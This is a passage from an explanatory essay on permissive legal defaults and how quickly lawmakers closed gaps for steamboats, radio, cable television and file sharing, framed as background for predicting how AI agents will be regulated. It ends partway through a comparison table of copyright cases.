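# How New Technologies Exploit Permissive Legal Defaults, and What That Predicts for AI Agents

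## Permissive legal defaults and how to time a legal gap

A permissive legal default allows anyone to carry on a new activity until a lawmaker, regulator or court forbids it or attaches conditions. The opposite is an authorisation default, which forbids the activity until an authority approves it. Most new products reach the market under a permissive default. Steamboats, home-rental websites and e-cigarettes did, and each was on the market for years before a rule aimed at it took hold. AI agents came to market in the same way. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as browsing, buying or running code, with little human direction at each step. The OECD explainer *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines the term similarly. Under both definitions, a program that chooses a flight and pays for it is an agent, but a chatbot that only answers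 questions about flights is not.

Sir Robert Megarry, an English judge, stated the permissive default explicitly in a 1979 ruling on telephone tapping. The dispute, which later reached the European Court of Human Rights as *Malone v. the United Kingdom* (1984), began when James Malone, an antique dealer, learned at his criminal trial that a police officer had notes of an intercepted telephone conversation in which he had taken part. Officials had intercepted calls from time to time since the introduction of the telephone, and no overall statute governed the practice. Malone argued in the High Court in London that tapping was unlawful because no law gave anyone the power to do it. Megarry answered that if tapping breaks no law "it requires no authorisation by statute or common law", a passage that *Malone v. the United Kingdom* quotes. He also thought that legislation was badly needed, but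 left that to Parliament. English lawyers have traditionally held that public bodies need legal authority to act, while private persons may do anything the law does not forbid, so Megarry's reasoning applies even more readily to a company with a new product.

The legal default for new products determines who must act first and who loses out during the delay. A hypothetical bedside lamp flickers too fast to see, and its maker says it helps people fall asleep. The maker can sell 10,000 a month. One buyer in 200 will get severe headaches from the lamp, but nobody knows this yet. Under a permissive default, the lamp goes on sale at once, and the people with headaches must notice the pattern, trace it to the lamp and persuade a regulator to act. If that takes two years, the maker will have sold 240,000 lamps and 1,200 people will have had the headaches. Under an authorisation default, the maker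 must pay for trials and file the results before selling any lamps. If that also takes two years, nobody gets headaches from the lamp in that time, but the maker earns nothing from it and the poor sleepers it would have helped continue to sleep badly.

Governments use both defaults. In the European Union, consumers must in most cases show that a product on the market is dangerous, but medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions, according to *The precautionary principle*, an official EUR-Lex summary of European Commission policy. The US Food and Drug Administration likewise approves a new drug for sale only after the company has provided evidence that it is safe.

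A legal gap is always a gap in some particular set of rules, so a newcomer under a permissive default is still subject to general law. The American law professors Crootof and Ard (2021) point out in *Structuring Techlaw* that the inventor of the first "thingamabob" must obey commercial law in selling it and is liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, for hitting someone with it. Similarly, the lamp's buyers could sue over their headaches from the first day, even though there is no rule on flicker.

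### Four ways to unsettle a regulator

Many inventions open no legal gap. When Netflix began renting out DVDs by post, it hurt the video-rental chain Blockbuster but caused regulators no trouble, because Blockbuster had already faced the same copyright questions and a company with no shops raised no zoning questions. Biber, Light and colleagues give this example in *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* (2017). They argue that regulators write rules around a certain sort of business, and that trouble starts when a newcomer organises itself differently. They distinguish four types of policy disruption.

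In an End-run, the newcomer resembles the regulated industry but argues that some feature of its technology or business model takes it outside the rules. This argument gets weaker as the resemblance gets closer. Biber and colleagues give the example of Uber, which they compare to a taxi company that sells its cars to its drivers, dispatches them by app, keeps a cut of each fare and says it is no longer a taxi company.

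An Exemption is an exception that lawmakers wrote deliberately and that the newcomer clearly fits. The US Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing, exempts some people who rent out a room in their own home. The Act's supporters accepted this as a compromise at a time when such owners found lodgers through newspaper advertisements. Airbnb hosts can use the same exemption on a scale that nobody had in mind at the time.

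A Gap exists where no set of rules covers the activity, or where one covers it only on a strained reading. The article's example is advertising based on people's internet searches. *Summary* (Light 2019), a short paper by one of the article's co-authors for a Capitol Hill seminar series, gives the first automobiles as an example.

In the fourth type, the Solution, existing rules instead obstruct an innovation that would reduce the harm those rules address, or serve the public better than the established industry does. For example, few homeowners would put solar panels on their roofs if a state commission had to approve each contract first.

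One company can fit several categories. Airbnb benefits from an Exemption on discrimination and attempts an End-run around zoning rules and hotel taxes. Companies also disagree about the labels. Uber describes itself as a Solution, while taxi companies describe it as an End-run. An End-run needs both a clever argument and weak enforcement. A homeowner cannot try one with solar panels because the grid operator has to approve the connection.

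Biber and colleagues identify four ways regulators can respond to a newcomer: keep it out (Block), let it in without applying the old rules (Free Pass), let it in and apply them (OldReg), or write new ones (NewReg). Light recounts how Uber met all four. Philadelphia at first declared it illegal, some places let it operate free of the taxi rules, and others applied some of those rules, such as background checks on drivers. California created a new legal category, the transportation network company. A government may also compensate the incumbents, the established companies or trades that a newcomer threatens.

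The type of disruption limits which responses a regulator can use. All four are available against an End-run, because the dispute is about what existing law means. In December 2015, for example, Tennessee's attorney general used OldReg by issuing an opinion that people who rented out their homes through Airbnb and similar websites were operating "hotels" and owed the hotel occupancy tax. If the newcomer plainly fits an exemption, or if no law applies, an agency can't use Block or OldReg until a legislature changes the law. That is a reason to expect End-runs to close faster, but an End-run also gives the company something to litigate, which can delay closure. Only the case histories can show which effect is stronger.

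By definition, the scheme covers only innovations that threaten an incumbent industry. That suits taxis and hotels but is a poorer fit for a new synthetic drug, which can harm people without taking customers from any established trade that would complain.

### Legal uncertainty and who has to make the case

Crootof and Ard start from uncertainty in the law, so their account doesn't need an incumbent. Their example is a self-driving car on a road with a speed limit. An application uncertainty is about whether a limit written for human drivers applies to the car at all. If it does, a normative uncertainty is about whether the limit still serves its purpose. A limit that allows for slow human reactions may not, while one meant to save fuel does. An institutional uncertainty is about whether a court, a legislature or a road-safety agency should decide.

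Application uncertainties can be gaps, where it is unclear whether any law applies, or overlaps, where several laws might apply and could conflict. The same situation can often be described either way. Crootof and Ard borrow a classroom exercise from the law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez, in which a country has one set of rules for houses and another for boats, and someone invents the houseboat. If it is both a house and a boat, a judge has to reconcile the two sets of rules, but if it is neither, the legislature has to write a new law. A company that would rather wait for a legislature than face a judge therefore has a financial incentive to call its product unprecedented.

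Until someone resolves the uncertainty, officials have to decide how to treat the product. Under what Crootof and Ard call the permissive approach, officials presume against new rules until someone has identified harms that are likely and serious enough to justify them. Under the precautionary approach, they restrict the product first, through a ban, a moratorium or a requirement that the seller prove it safe. A regulator who commissions a cost-benefit study still has to choose between the two, because the product is either on sale or off sale while the study runs, and waiting for the results before regulating is the permissive approach.

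Lawmakers have good reasons to wait. They cannot examine every small invention, and some alarming technologies never arrive. In the late 1960s and 1970s, some international lawyers proposed treaty regimes for weather-modification technologies that did not materialise. Rules written later can also draw on evidence of actual harm. By then, however, makers and users may have built so much around a design that nobody will pay to change it, which is why many household appliances and voting machines remain vulnerable to hacking.

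Crootof and Ard put more weight on a political objection. Under the permissive approach, the people harmed by a product have to argue for a rule. They are often numerous and scattered, each with a small stake, while the companies opposing them are few and have a large one. The health risks of leaded petrol were known by the 1920s, but industry lobbyists held off regulation for more than fifty years. Deepfakes, which are artificially generated videos, threatened politicians themselves, and Congress legislated roughly a year after the public became aware of them. These two examples were picked to illustrate the theory and do not test it, and the deepfake law is limited. It requires the Director of National Intelligence to notify the congressional intelligence committees of foreign deepfakes aimed at American politics, but it places no restrictions on the people who make them.

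An advantage of the precautionary approach is that the maker of a safe product wrongly kept off the market has both the money and the motive to prove the mistake, whereas people injured by a dangerous product wrongly allowed onto it are as scattered as before. But caution also harms people, including patients who die while regulators are still testing a cancer drug that would have saved them.

### Why "how long did the law take?" has no single answer

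The "roughly a year" figure for deepfakes depends on when one starts counting. Liu, Maas and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, date the technique to 2017 and the first laws against it to 2019, a gap of about two years. Virginia banned deepfakes in non-consensual pornography that summer, and California and China adopted measures in the autumn. The federal statute that Crootof and Ard have in mind came later, in December 2019, but their interval is shorter because they count from when the public noticed deepfakes, not from when the technique emerged.

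Four dates keep such differences in view:

1. the first commercial use of the technology;
2. the first serious recorded harm or dispute;
3. the first binding rule aimed at the activity;
4. the first rule that changed what companies or users did.

Suppose the flickering lamp went on sale in March 2010. In June 2014, a hospital reported a cluster of patients with headaches. In September 2016, one state required a warning label. Makers printed it on the underside of the box, and buyers ignored it. In January 2021, a national limit on flicker took effect, and makers redesigned the lamp.

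| Counting from | To the warning label (September 2016) | To the flicker limit (January 2021) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First sale (March 2010) | 6 years 6 months | 10 years 10 months |
| Hospital report (June 2014) | 2 years 3 months | 6 years 7 months |

All four answers are correct, but the longest is almost five times the shortest. People can therefore cite the same lamp as evidence that lawmakers are slow, because it went without an effective rule for nearly eleven years, or that they are prompt, because a state acted within twenty-seven months of the first sign of harm.

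Unless another start or end is stated, closing time means the interval from the first date to the third, which is six and a half years for the lamp. Those two dates are usually the easiest to document. The measure can overstate the gap because it includes years when the product may have been in a few hundred bedrooms and hurt no one. It can also understate the gap because it stops at the first binding rule, even if that rule did nothing.

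Some cases are hard to time even this way. A product may be illegal in one state and sold openly in the next, so a closing time applies only to a particular technology in a particular place. In an End-run, a court may eventually hold that the old law applied all along. Legally, there was then never a gap, but the company operated for years as if there were one, so it is sensible to use the date of the ruling as the closing time. Practice can also change without a binding rule. The British Post Office arranged telephone taps directly with the police until 1937, when, according to the European Court of Human Rights, ministers decided as a matter of policy that each tap should have a minister's warrant. An activity that still has no rule has no closing time, so it is left out of any average, which makes lawmakers look faster than they are.

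The same five questions apply to every technology from the steamboat to the AI agent. The first is what the legal default was when the product went on sale, and whether the company relied on a true gap, an exemption or an end-run. The second is whom the product harmed, since that affects whether anyone could organise to demand a rule. The third is who responded, whether a court, an agency, or a state or national legislature. The fourth is how long the response took, and which two dates are used to measure it. The fifth is what became of the companies. Some of them had planned for the legal fight from the start, a strategy that the law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry call regulatory entrepreneurship, meaning building a business whose plan depends on changing the law. The strategy works only if the company survives until the law changes.

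## Steamboats and radio, 1807 to 1927

American steamboats ran for 31 years before Congress passed a law on their boilers, and for 45 before it passed one that measurably reduced explosions. Congress closed the gap in radio law much faster. In April 1926 a court decided that stations could ignore the wavelengths in their licences, and Congress replaced the law ten months later.

### The first boiler laws

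Robert Fulton's *North River*, the first commercially successful steamboat, began running on the Hudson in 1807. The New York legislature gave Fulton and his backer, Robert Livingston, a monopoly on steam navigation in the state's waters, but no law set standards for boilers or the people who tended them. This was a true gap, although an injured passenger could still sue for negligence.

The first deadly steamboat explosion came on 9 June 1816, when the *Washington* blew up near Marietta, Ohio, and threw scalding water over its crew. *The Future Of An Explosion*, a history in the magazine *Invention & Technology*, describes the city and state responses. In 1817 a panel of Philadelphia's city council recommended testing boilers and locking one safety valve to prevent tampering, but the state legislature ignored the advice. Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826, and several other states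 followed, but these laws covered only travel within each state and achieved very little.

In *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), the Supreme Court struck down New York's steamboat monopoly and confirmed Congress's authority over commerce on navigable waters. Builders launched many more steamboats, and more of them exploded. In 1824, the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed more than a third of the 34 people aboard. A House bill to outlaw high-pressure boilers soon failed. In February 1830, the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed about 60 people.

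This time the House told the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. He paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for mechanics and inventors, to find out why boilers burst. The Institute's team experimented on glass and iron boilers for several years and blew some up in a quarry. The team found that adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, although many people believed that the water flashed into steam and burst the boiler. It also found that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler as surely as a sudden one.

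*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains that the practical danger was low water in the boiler. The pump that fed the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fire going at stops to save time, so the water level sank and the fire weakened the exposed metal. As a result, most explosions happened at or near a dock.

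The Institute sent Congress its findings in 1836 and 1837 and recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties. One member's view, which Daniel Webster repeated, was "Let the Government attend to its own business". The Senate passed a bill in January 1838, but the House resisted it until the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati on 25 April. Langlois and colleagues put the deaths at 151. *Invention & Technology* reports more than 300 passengers and 117 survivors, which implies more than 180 deaths. The bill became law on 7 July.

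The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required a boiler inspection every six months and a hull inspection every year. A crew member whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter. In a suit for damages, a boiler explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise.

These rules were weak in practice. A federal judge appointed the inspectors, but the owner called them in and paid them five dollars each, their only income from the work. They had to certify whether a boiler was "sound and fit for use", but the act specified no test, and they could not tell by looking whether a boiler would hold. Owners had to file the certificate, but the act did not state that a boat would lose its licence if the certificate was unfavourable. The act also required captains to open the safety valve at stops, which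 let off steam but put no water in the boiler. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

The U.S. Congress's second steamboat act, of 30 August 1852, fixed most of this for boats that carried passengers.

| | 1838 act | 1852 act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors | Local experts on a $5 fee from the owner | Local federal boards, under nine supervising inspectors on $1,500 a year |
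| Boiler test | None specified | Yearly water-pressure test at one and a half times the working limit (high-pressure boilers) |
| Working pressure | No limit | 110 pounds per square inch for a new high-pressure boiler of standard size |
| Water supply | No rule | Ample supply at all times, whether the boat was moving or not |
| Boiler iron | No rule | Plates stamped with the maker's name and the quality of the iron |
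| Engineers | Owner to hire "experienced and skilful" ones | Yearly licence, which inspectors could revoke |
| Explosion as evidence of negligence | Yes | No |

The pressure test mattered most. An inspector filled the boiler with water and raised the pressure above the boiler's working limit, so that a weak plate would fail before it held back any steam.

By 1852 part of the steamboat industry wanted a law. Western owners asked for government-funded inspections and the licensing of engineers, though ship owners on the east coast tended to oppose the bill. Owners also persuaded Congress to drop the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have protected careful owners from rivals who saved money by hiring unqualified engineers.

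### Were the rivers getting safer anyway?

The historian John G. Burke gave the best-known account of these laws in 1966. He argued that the unregulated system failed. Explosions killed 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848, by one estimate. In Burke's view, public anger and scientific knowledge together gradually weakened the belief that an owner's self-interest would keep passengers safe.

Langlois and colleagues checked whether the system was failing by dividing explosions and deaths on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860 by person-miles, where one person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile. Their figures work out at four explosions and 30 deaths in 1825, and 16 explosions and 238 deaths in 1852, so newspaper readers saw more and more disasters. But traffic grew about fortyfold between those years, from 50 million person-miles to two billion, so explosions per person-mile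 fell by about nine-tenths and deaths per person-mile by about four-fifths.

The authors credit this trend to better machinery and better management. To separate it from the effect of the laws, they ran a regression, which estimated each law's effect after accounting for the passage of time, the age of the fleet and crowding on board. After the 1852 act, explosions per person-mile were about 65 per cent lower than those factors alone would predict. The 1838 act had no statistically significant effect. Explosions fell from 14 in 1838 to seven in 1839, but were back up to 11 in 1842.

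They also projected the explosion rate forward to 1860 from its trend before the act. Multiplied by the traffic, this gives about 130 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with the 47 that occurred. The actual rate was less than a quarter of the projected rate in 1853 but more than half of it by 1860, so some of the reduction the law achieved would probably have come later without it.

The law may not be the only cause of the drop. Pumps that kept feeding the boiler while a boat was stopped came into wide use just before 1852, as did glass water gauges and stronger boiler heads. The Franklin Institute's report had a first printing of only 500 copies, but it reached many more people in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included long abstracts of it in a report with a print run of 10,000. However, tests for a similar drop starting in 1848 or 1850 found none, which suggests that the act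 did contribute.

These figures contradict Burke's picture of a system out of control, but they still support regulation. The market was already making boilers safer, and a compulsory pressure test sped up the improvement. Philadelphia's panel had recommended boiler tests in 1817, 35 years before Congress required them.

### A radio licence the Secretary could not refuse

The Radio Act of 1912 (reprinted in Kahn 1984, *Documents of American Broadcasting*) set a permissive default in practice, although it looked like an authorisation default. Anyone who transmitted across state lines without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce risked a $500 fine, but the Secretary had to license every applicant who met the act's conditions. Congress had wireless telegraphy in mind and wrote the technical regulations itself. The House committee compared the licences to the papers that the government issued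 to merchant ships, because they were meant to list stations rather than choose between them.

This caused little trouble while there were more wavelengths than stations. On 2 November 1920, KDKA in Pittsburgh broadcast the national election results, which most sources count as the first commercial broadcast, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*. By 1923 there were several hundred stations, and the Secretary, Herbert Hoover, had to find wavelengths for them.

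Intercity Radio, which sent wireless telegrams between New York and other cities, was the first company to test Hoover's powers in court. Its licence expired in November 1921, and Hoover refused to issue another because he could find no wavelength that would not interfere with other stations. Intercity obtained a court order requiring him to issue one. Hoover appealed, but in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co* (1923), the appeals court upheld the order. It found that Congress had set all the conditions for a licence and had left the Secretary of Commerce no discretion to refuse one. As evidence, the judges cited the chairman of the Senate committee, who had told colleagues that issuing licences was "compulsory". Hoover could choose the wavelength likely to cause the least interference, but he could not refuse a licence on the grounds that every wavelength would cause some.

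Hoover took the remark about choosing wavelengths as permission to assign them. He gave each station a frequency and limited power and hours so that several stations could share the same frequency. Stations mostly cooperated. But by November 1925, almost 600 were on the air, 175 more had applied and every channel was taken, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). Hoover then stopped licensing new broadcasters, although the Intercity ruling gave him no right to.

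Zenith, a radio manufacturer, owned the Chicago station WJAZ. The station's licence allowed it to broadcast for two hours a week, from ten to midnight on Thursdays, and only when General Electric's Denver station was not using the wavelength. Zenith readily admitted breaking these terms, according to Bethel University's summary *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc*, which also covers the Zenith case. The government prosecuted the company and its president, Eugene McDonald, over broadcasts on 19 December 1925 and three other dates.

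On 16 April 1926, in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation*, a federal court in Illinois ruled for Zenith, which had been charged with operating without a proper licence. Zenith had a licence but had broken restrictions imposed by Hoover, and the court held that the act gave him no power to make his own regulations. The act also did not explain how he should choose between two stations that wanted the same hours, and the court refused to convict anyone under a criminal law that unclear.

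Zenith's defence was closer to circumventing the law than to exploiting a gap in it. The 1912 act plainly covered radio stations, but Zenith had found that the part of the system it disliked had no legal basis.

Hoover asked the Justice Department what powers he had left. On 8 July the acting attorney general, William Donovan, replied that broadcasters still needed a licence, but that Hoover could not limit their hours, power or the length of the licence. Hoover could assign a station's normal wavelength, but the station was free to use others. The next day Hoover gave up regulating and asked the stations to regulate themselves.

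### The rush for wavelengths

They did not. Almost 200 new stations opened between July 1926 and February 1927, according to a later Supreme Court opinion, while Time's *Radio* counted more than 200 in less than a year. The new stations used any frequency they liked, and older stations changed frequency, raised their power and stayed on the air longer. The Supreme Court wrote that "with everybody on the air, nobody could be heard." Signals on the same or neighbouring frequencies mixed in the receiver and came out as howls and squeals.

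On 7 December President Coolidge told Congress that the confusion could destroy radio's value. The next day he signed a stopgap resolution that limited new and renewed broadcasting licences to 90 days. The Radio Act followed on 23 February 1927. It created a five-member Federal Radio Commission that could assign frequencies, transmitting power and hours, and refuse a licence that would not serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Act limited broadcasting licences to three years. *The Radio Act of 1927 as a Product of Progressivism* (Goodman, 2017) finds that, besides interference, members of Congress feared that radio would spread radical politics and indecent language and let a few owners monopolise opinion.

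Congress passed the act ten months after the Zenith ruling, but it had been working on radio legislation for years. Representative Wallace White had introduced a radio bill in 1922. The House passed a later one on 15 March 1926, a month before the ruling, and the Senate passed its own version on 2 July. The breakdown pushed the two chambers to settle their differences, but most of the drafting was already done. The first law written for broadcasting came six years and almost four months after KDKA's first broadcast, which is still about a fifth of the time that steamboat passengers waited for the 1838 act.

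### Why radio took less time

Steamboat explosions killed many of their victims, who often had no connection with one another beyond being on the same boat. The owners were easier to organise, and they refused to help Ingham's investigators, arguing that explosions were not the government's business. Radio interference hurt the industry as well as its customers. A station that spent money on an orchestra lost its audience when a newcomer took the same wavelength, so broadcasters and manufacturers joined listeners in asking for rules. McDonald himself had headed the National Association of Broadcasters, which wanted more uniform regulation than the 1912 act provided, according to Radio World, a trade magazine.

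Visibility alone cannot explain the difference, since steamboat explosions were highly visible too. But each explosion was brief and local. Congress took up steamboat safety in 1824, 1830 and 1838, each time after a disaster, and dropped it twice. Radio interference returned every evening in homes across the country. Its cause and remedy were also obvious, whereas in the 1840s people were still arguing about why boilers exploded, years after the Franklin Institute had reported on the subject.

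Congress had constitutional power over both industries but was surer of its role in radio. Many members in the 1830s, most of them Democrats, regarded a steamboat's boiler as the owner's private property and doubted that the government should interfere with it. Few people made that argument about the airwaves, which Congress had claimed to control since 1912. Some towns tried to regulate radio first. *Regulation before Regulation* (Kirkpatrick, 2011) describes how Atchison, Kansas, outlawed unnecessary electrical disturbance of the town's atmosphere in 1923. But lawyers and judges insisted that all radio was interstate commerce, which left regulation to Congress. Kirkpatrick thinks they were more confident than the law justified.

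It is hard to say how much each of these differences mattered, because the two industries were a century apart. By 1926 federal regulation was ordinary, partly because the steamboat acts had set the precedent.

### What the first movers kept

Zenith escaped punishment and did well afterwards. In 1958 Television Digest listed McDonald among the industry's highest-paid executives, at more than $400,000 a year. There is little reason to credit the court victory, because Zenith mainly made sets. *The Courts Aid in the Radio Tangle* (1927), in the trade magazine Radio Broadcast, said WJAZ had caused the mess "almost singlehanded", and the magazine later wrote that the station's win had brought stagnation to the radio industry. WJAZ went off the air in 1931.

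Stations that had seized a good wavelength briefly seemed to have a legal claim to it. In early 1927 *Radio Broadcast* reported that courts were upholding the rights of whoever had used a wavelength first. But Congress's December resolution had already required every licence applicant to give up any claim based on earlier use, and the Radio Act repeated the condition. The commission later ended the licences of two Illinois stations and gave their frequency to one in Gary, Indiana. An appeals court reversed the decision, but the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the commission in *Federal Radio Commission v. Nelson Bros.* (1933).

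The national networks fared better, because the 1927 act left them almost unregulated. Kahn notes that it was vague about networks and advertising, which came to dominate the industry. By 1938 NBC and CBS stations, including affiliates, had more than 85 per cent of the country's night-time broadcasting power. In 1941 the commission's successor, the Federal Communications Commission, said it might well have barred networks from owning stations if the question had been new. By then too many businesses depended on the arrangement, so it imposed narrower limits and let the networks keep most of their stations.

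## Cable television, file sharing and online retail, 1948 to 2018

The Radio Act protected a station's wavelength, but it did not stop other companies from picking up the signal and selling it. Cable television operators did so from about 1948 and paid the stations and film studios nothing. When the studios sued, the operators answered that they only supplied the aerial and that their customers were the ones watching television. This argument, attribution to the user, holds that the customer performs the regulated act, not the company supplying the tool. Sony, Napster and Aereo later made versions of it, as did the AI company Perplexity when Amazon sued over its shopping agent. Online retailers used a different legal gap, which the Supreme Court had created by limiting which sellers had to collect sales tax.

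### An aerial on a hill

Early cable systems served towns where hills blocked television signals. Histories of the industry usually start in 1948, when the first shared aerials went up in Pennsylvania and Oregon, although the U.S. Copyright Office's *The Cable and Satellite Carrier Compulsory Licenses* (1992) dates the industry to the 1950s. The Fortnightly Corporation ran systems in Clarksburg and Fairmont, West Virginia. Its hilltop aerials picked up five stations from cities 52 to 82 miles away, and cables carried the signals to subscribers' homes. In 1960 about 13,000 of the 20,500 homes in the two areas subscribed, for $3.75 to $5 a month.

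United Artists had licensed films to those five stations, in some cases on terms that forbade cable carriage, and it sued Fortnightly for copyright infringement. The Copyright Act of 1909 gave owners a list of exclusive rights, and any use not on the list was free. United Artists relied on the right to perform a work in public for profit, so the courts had to decide whether a company that passes on a broadcast "performs" the work.

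Two lower courts held that a cable company performs the programmes it carries. The appeals court asked how much Fortnightly had done to bring about the viewing, and found that it had done a great deal. In June 1968 the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the lower court's test would also apply to a landlord who puts up a shared aerial, or a shop that sells television sets. He asked instead what function the company served. Courts had long treated broadcasters as performers and viewers as their audience. He reasoned that a householder who put an aerial on a hill and ran a cable home would not be performing the programmes, and neither would several neighbours who shared the cost. Fortnightly did the same, except that a business owned the aerial. The government's lawyers had suggested a compromise between the two industries, but the Court left that to Congress.

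The comparison with a householder fitted less well once cable companies used microwave relays to import stations from far beyond the reach of any aerial. According to a brief in the next case, a system in Farmington, New Mexico, carried a Los Angeles station although 113 others were as close or closer. CBS and several programme producers sued Teleprompter, which ran that system and others, and an appeals court held that importing distant stations counted as performing. In 1974 the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that distance did not change what the cable company did for its viewers and that picking a station was not the same as picking its programmes. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, called the practice theft and said that a company that carried programmes hundreds of miles into a new market was doing a broadcaster's job.

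The dispute was partly about money. A studio sells a series to a network and later to stations in other cities, and those stations will pay less if cable has already shown the episodes there. The majority answered that advertisers pay for viewers, so a station with a bigger audience could charge them more and pay the studios more. It had no evidence for this, and a Los Angeles car dealer has little reason to pay for viewers in New Mexico. National advertisers had more reason to. From 1976 a satellite carried Turner Broadcasting's Atlanta station to cable systems far outside the city. Turner's yearly payments for programmes rose from $710,000 in 1975 to $13.57 million in 1983, according to the Justice Department's brief in *Hubbard Broadcasting, Inc., Petitioner v. Southern Satellite Systems, Inc*.

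### The compulsory licence

Although cable companies owed nothing under copyright law, they had to obey the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In March 1966 the FCC began to require a hearing before a cable system could import a distant station into a major market. The backlog of requests amounted to a freeze. In 1968 the FCC proposed letting cable systems import any station that consented, but in trials almost every broadcaster refused. In 1972 it replaced the freeze with quotas and let local stations in the largest markets block imported programmes for which they held exclusive rights.

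Congress authorised studies for a new copyright act in 1955, but the dispute over cable held the act up for almost ten years. In 1967 the House struck the cable provision from its bill to try to save the rest. In 1971 a White House official, Clay Whitehead, offered the cable, broadcasting and copyright industries a take-it-or-leave-it deal. The FCC would let cable companies carry some distant stations, and all sides would support a law requiring cable companies to pay royalties. The cable companies accepted because they feared that the freeze would otherwise drag on. The cable and film trade associations agreed a royalty formula in April 1976, and President Ford signed the Copyright Act in October.

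The Act redefined "perform" so that anyone who shows a programme's images performs it, including a viewer at home. Only public performances need permission, but these now included sending a programme to the public "by means of any device or process", which covered cable. On its own, the change would have required every cable company to negotiate with the owner of every programme on every channel, which Congress thought impractical. Congress therefore created a compulsory licence, a permission that copyright owners cannot withhold, at a price set by law.

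A cable system may carry any broadcast that FCC rules allow without asking the copyright owners, provided it leaves the programmes and advertisements unaltered. Twice a year it must report its receipts from subscribers and pay a share of them. A system that breaks these terms infringes copyright. It pays mainly for distant stations and almost nothing for local ones, which people nearby could watch anyway. Larger systems pay more with each distant station they add. Under the 1976 Act, the Copyright Office collected the money and passed it to a tribunal, which divided it among the copyright owners.

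The royalty pool grew from $13 million in 1978 to $165 million in 1990, by which time more than 60 per cent of television households had cable. Broadcasters complained that the price was too low and that little of the money reached them. The FCC had abolished its quotas in 1980, so the cable companies kept the licence without the restrictions that had pushed them to accept it. Counting from 1948, the FCC took 18 years to issue general cable rules, and copyright payments took 30 years to begin.

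### When the customer presses the button

The 1976 Act settled the question for cable, but other companies could still attribute copying to their users. Sony had begun selling its Betamax video recorder in the United States in 1975, and Universal and Disney sued the next year. Sony itself recorded nothing, so the studios argued that it was liable for helping its customers infringe. Lawyers call this secondary liability, as opposed to the direct liability of whoever does the copying.

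In January 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. Most owners of Sony's video recorder used it to record a broadcast and watch it later, and the majority held that this was fair use, an exception that permits some unlicensed copying. A company could sell copying equipment as long as the equipment was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Sony also had no dealings with its customers after the sale, so it could not supervise what they recorded.

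Napster launched in June 1999. Its software listed the music files on each user's computer in an index on Napster's servers. When someone searched for a song, the server supplied the address of a computer that had it, and the file travelled directly between the two users, so Napster itself never copied the song. Record companies sued that December.

In February 2001 a federal appeals court in California agreed that Napster's users did the copying, but found that they were infringing. The judges followed *Sony* in refusing to hold the company liable merely because people could misuse its system. But Napster knew about particular infringing files, could search its index for them and could bar the users who shared them. It also had a financial interest in letting the sharing continue, since more music attracted more users. Napster closed the service in July 2001 and filed for bankruptcy the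 following year.

Other companies concluded that Napster's mistake was its central index. Grokster and StreamCast distributed file-sharing programs that worked without one, and two lower courts ruled in their favour. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them despite their more limited control over users, because there was strong evidence that they had promoted the software for infringement and courted former Napster users.

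In 2006 Cablevision, a New York cable company, announced a video recorder that would sit in its own building instead of the customer's living room, which gave it more control than Sony had kept. The customer chose a programme with a remote control, and Cablevision's computers stored a separate copy for that customer. In August 2008 a federal appeals court in New York ruled for Cablevision. It held that the customer made the copy by choosing the programme and giving the command. It also held that playback was not a public performance, because only one subscriber could receive it.

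Cablevision had an easier case than Napster because it already paid for licences to carry the channels and the studios had sued it only for direct infringement. The court therefore did not have to decide whether customers were infringing with Cablevision's help.

### Aereo and the limits of the argument

Aereo designed its service around the Cablevision ruling. From 2012 its New York subscribers could watch and record local television over the internet, and Aereo paid the broadcasters nothing. Although one large aerial would have been enough, Aereo installed thousands of dime-sized ones and assigned one to each subscriber for the length of a programme. It streamed the programme from a separate copy saved for each subscriber, so that every transmission would count as private.

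The lower courts followed the Cablevision ruling and refused to halt the service. The Supreme Court reversed them by six votes to three in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo, Inc* (2014). Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that Congress had amended the Copyright Act largely to overturn *Fortnightly* and *Teleprompter*, and that Aereo was doing what the cable companies in those cases had done: using its own equipment to pick up broadcasts and pass them on to paying subscribers. Breyer thought it made no difference to viewers or broadcasters that Aereo's system stayed idle until a subscriber clicked, whereas cable sent every channel all the time. He also argued that if small aerials put Aereo outside the Act, cable companies could install them too and stop paying for broadcasts.

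Justice Antonin Scalia dissented because he thought only whoever selects the copyrighted work should be directly liable, and Aereo's subscribers did the selecting. He compared the company to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card. Scalia agreed that the service ought not to be allowed, but said the broadcasters had other claims that might stop it. If those failed, Aereo had found a loophole. He wrote that good lawyers are supposed to find loopholes and use them, and that closing them is up to Congress, not the Court. He also predicted that judging a service by its likeness to cable would cause confusion for years. Breyer tried to limit that confusion by saying that a user's choice of content might well matter for other kinds of service, and by leaving cloud storage for a later case.

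Aereo suspended its service three days after the ruling. It then argued that if it resembled a cable system, it should be entitled to the compulsory licence that cable systems get. The Copyright Office and a federal court rejected this argument, and Aereo filed for bankruptcy in November 2014.

| Case | What the company ran after signing up or selling to the customer | Who had paid the copyright owners | Result |
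| --- | --- | --- | --- |
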